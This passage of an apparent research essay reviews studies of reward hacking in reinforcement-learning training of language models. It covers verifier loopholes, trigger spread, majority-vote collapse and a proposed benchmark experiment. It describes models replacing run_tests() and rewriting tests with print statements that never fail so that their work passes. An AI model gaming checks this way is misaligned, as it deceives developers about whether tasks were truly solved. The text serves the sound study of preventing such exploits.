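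| Trigger at the start | Its responses are right more often than average | Its responses are right less often than average |
|---|---|---|
| More common | The trigger spreads and accuracy levels off | The trigger spreads and accuracy collapses |
| Less common | The trigger spreads with correct reasoning and accuracy levels off | The trigger fades and does little harm |

The last case resembles the early part of the toy model, where a common honest strategy extends its lead over a rare exploit. The runs lasted 500 steps, so they don't show whether the exploit would eventually return. A bonus for rare accepted responses would be most dangerous here, because it would reinforce a trigger that was already becoming rarer under ordinary training.

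The verifier's average error rate predicted the outcome poorly. In another test, the verifier accepted answers within a certain distance of the right one. Accepting wrong answers only if they were too high, or only if they were too low, halved the range that could pass. Training still ended with worse accuracy, particularly for OLMo, probably because the errors all pushed the model in one direction.

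Using the correct verifier in one step out of ten prevented most of the harm when accuracy would otherwise have levelled off. When accuracy would have collapsed, the developers needed to use it in every second step. In most cases the trigger still spread, but the model combined it with correct reasoning. Counting trigger words would then have overstated the harm, so Egashira and colleagues needed to measure true accuracy separately.

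Real test suites have accidental loopholes too. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 short Python tasks from the MBPP dataset. One set of runs used the original tests, about three per task, and the other used about 105 newer tests per task. Each set had five seeds and 400 steps, and Zhang fixed the main analysis before seeing the data.

About 15% of the responses that passed the original tests failed the newer ones. This share barely changed during training, rising from 14.5% in the first quarter to 15.2% in the last. The two sets of models also performed almost equally on held-out problems, with a gap of 0.20 percentage points (90% confidence interval −0.42 to 0.74). Longer runs of 800 steps with two other models showed no increase in the share either, although one of these experiments could have missed a moderate rise.

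Only about half of the accepted errors were actually wrong programs. The rest came mostly from faults in the newer tests, such as rejecting correct code. But the wrong programs did receive a real advantage. In about 12% of the groups with at least one accepted response, every accepted response failed the newer tests, so all the positive reward in those groups went to suspect code.

The errors probably didn't spread because they had little in common. On the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, and the untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake. A program that wrongly passes one task's tests also usually won't pass another's. Replacing run_tests(), by contrast, works on every problem in the benchmark, so each success on one problem makes the model more likely to do it on the others.

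Developers can find such accidental loopholes before training. Zhang sampled 16 solutions per task from the starting model, kept those that passed the original tests, and measured how many failed the newer ones. Across tasks, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.80 with accepted errors during training. On tasks the check flagged, 45.9% of accepted responses were errors, compared with 2.1% on the rest.

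An exploit's chances also depend on how often honest work earns a reward. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, gave two models with 3 to 4 billion parameters permission to rewrite the tests for LeetCode problems. In five seeds for each model, the behaviour changed in the same order:

1. For about ten steps, the models often rewrote the tests, but usually with checks that their own solutions failed.
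2. Until about step 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems honestly and rarely succeeded.
3. They then returned to rewriting the tests, this time with print statements that could never fail, and this exploit took over.

On easier problems, Phi-4-mini solved enough of them that it did not return to hacking, but Llama-3.2-3B still did. Wu and Tang then limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update. Lowering the limit from 50 to 10 shortened the honest phase and made both models hack sooner.

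This experiment points to a risk in pass@k training, which also removes much of the reward for honest solutions. The comparison isn't exact, because the limit applied only to correct solutions, while pass@k also reduces the exploit's weight once it becomes common. The experiment also shows that an early fall in hacking can be temporary. If it had stopped at step 20, it would have shown the exploit declining.

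### When the reward pays for agreement

Some rewards make a narrow policy the best one. With a majority-vote reward, the model answers each question several times and earns a reward for every answer that matches the most common one, so a model that always gives the same answer to a question gets a perfect score. If five of eight answers are 12 and three are 15, training makes 12 more likely whether or not it is right.

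Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained several models this way. Qwen2.5-3B improved at science questions for a while, then moved towards a single output and collapsed after 500 steps. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved on mathematics and science, probably because its most common answers were right often enough to be useful. A related reward, based on the model's confidence in its own answers, led to collapse in every setting.

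A gated diversity bonus wouldn't fix this problem. The gate would pass only responses with the majority answer, so the bonus would encourage different arguments for that answer even if it were wrong. A bonus for unusual final answers would counteract the collapse directly, but it would also counteract the reward when the majority was right. The developer needs some independent evidence of correctness to know whether to favour the bonus or the reward.

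Diversity at the start of training didn't protect models either. When Rahman and colleagues trained on only eight mathematics problems with a correct verifier, Llama-3.2-3B gave more varied responses than the Qwen models. But it came close to its maximum training reward after 55 steps, compared with 302 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and improved by 10.8 points on the MATH-500 benchmark, compared with 29.7. Much of Llama's variety came from responses whose reasoning didn't support their answers, and its advantage in diversity disappeared when the researchers counted only responses with sound reasoning. The comparison shows that a high diversity score can coexist with memorised answers, but the models differ in too many other ways for it to show that diversity has no effect.

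### The experiment that is still missing

No published experiment seems to have trained a language model with pass@k rewards, a diversity bonus or negative-sample reinforcement in an environment with a known exploit and then measured what share of its outputs used the exploit. GARDO comes closest, but it covers image generation and tests its diversity term only alongside other defences. Moya and colleagues used a known exploit and a hidden grader, but they tested audits. The models that padded their answers to earn a diversity bonus were exploiting the bonus itself rather than a flaw in the environment.

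The run_tests() benchmark could fill this gap. It has a rare exploit that reliably takes over a run, an accurate hidden grader, and a version without the loophole. The test should compare five objectives: GRPO, pass@4, a gated diversity bonus, negative-sample reinforcement, and replay of checked solutions.

With the diversity bonus, the exploit's final share will depend on how the developer counts strategies. Models in the benchmark wrote test functions that did nothing, printed results without checking them, checked only a few hard-coded answers, or contained wrong test cases that matched the model's own solution. If the bonus treated these four exploits and two honest approaches as equally valuable, the exploits' combined share would settle at 67%. The experiment should therefore include a version that counts every way of replacing the tests as a single strategy.

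The developer should first use the version without the loophole to choose a learning rate for each objective, so that all of them reach a similar true success rate in a similar number of steps. The main comparison would then use the version with the loophole and train ten runs per objective, each with a different seed, for 400 steps. If the exploit took over in eight runs with GRPO and two with another objective, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large only about 2% of the time. Eight against three would be less convincing, at about 7%. At the benchmark's speed and prices, these 50 runs would take about 1,200 GPU-hours and cost roughly $4,000, plus the cost of any model that labels strategies.

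A second set of runs should use only problems that the starting model sometimes solves, because in the toy model pass@4 speeds up the exploit mainly on problems that the starting model never solves. If pass@4 speeds up the exploit on the full set but slows it on this subset, the toy model correctly explains why the results differ. If pass@4 speeds up the exploit on both, developers should avoid pass@k training wherever they suspect a loophole.

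After the 400 steps, the developer should protect the real tests and continue training for another 100 steps. An objective protects against takeover if its hacked share stays lower than GRPO's at the same true success rate and is still low at step 400. If the hacked share rises just as far but later, the objective only delays the takeover, giving the developer more time to find the exploit. If the exploit takes over but honest solutions return sooner than under GRPO once the tests are protected, the objective helps the model recover but doesn't prevent takeover.
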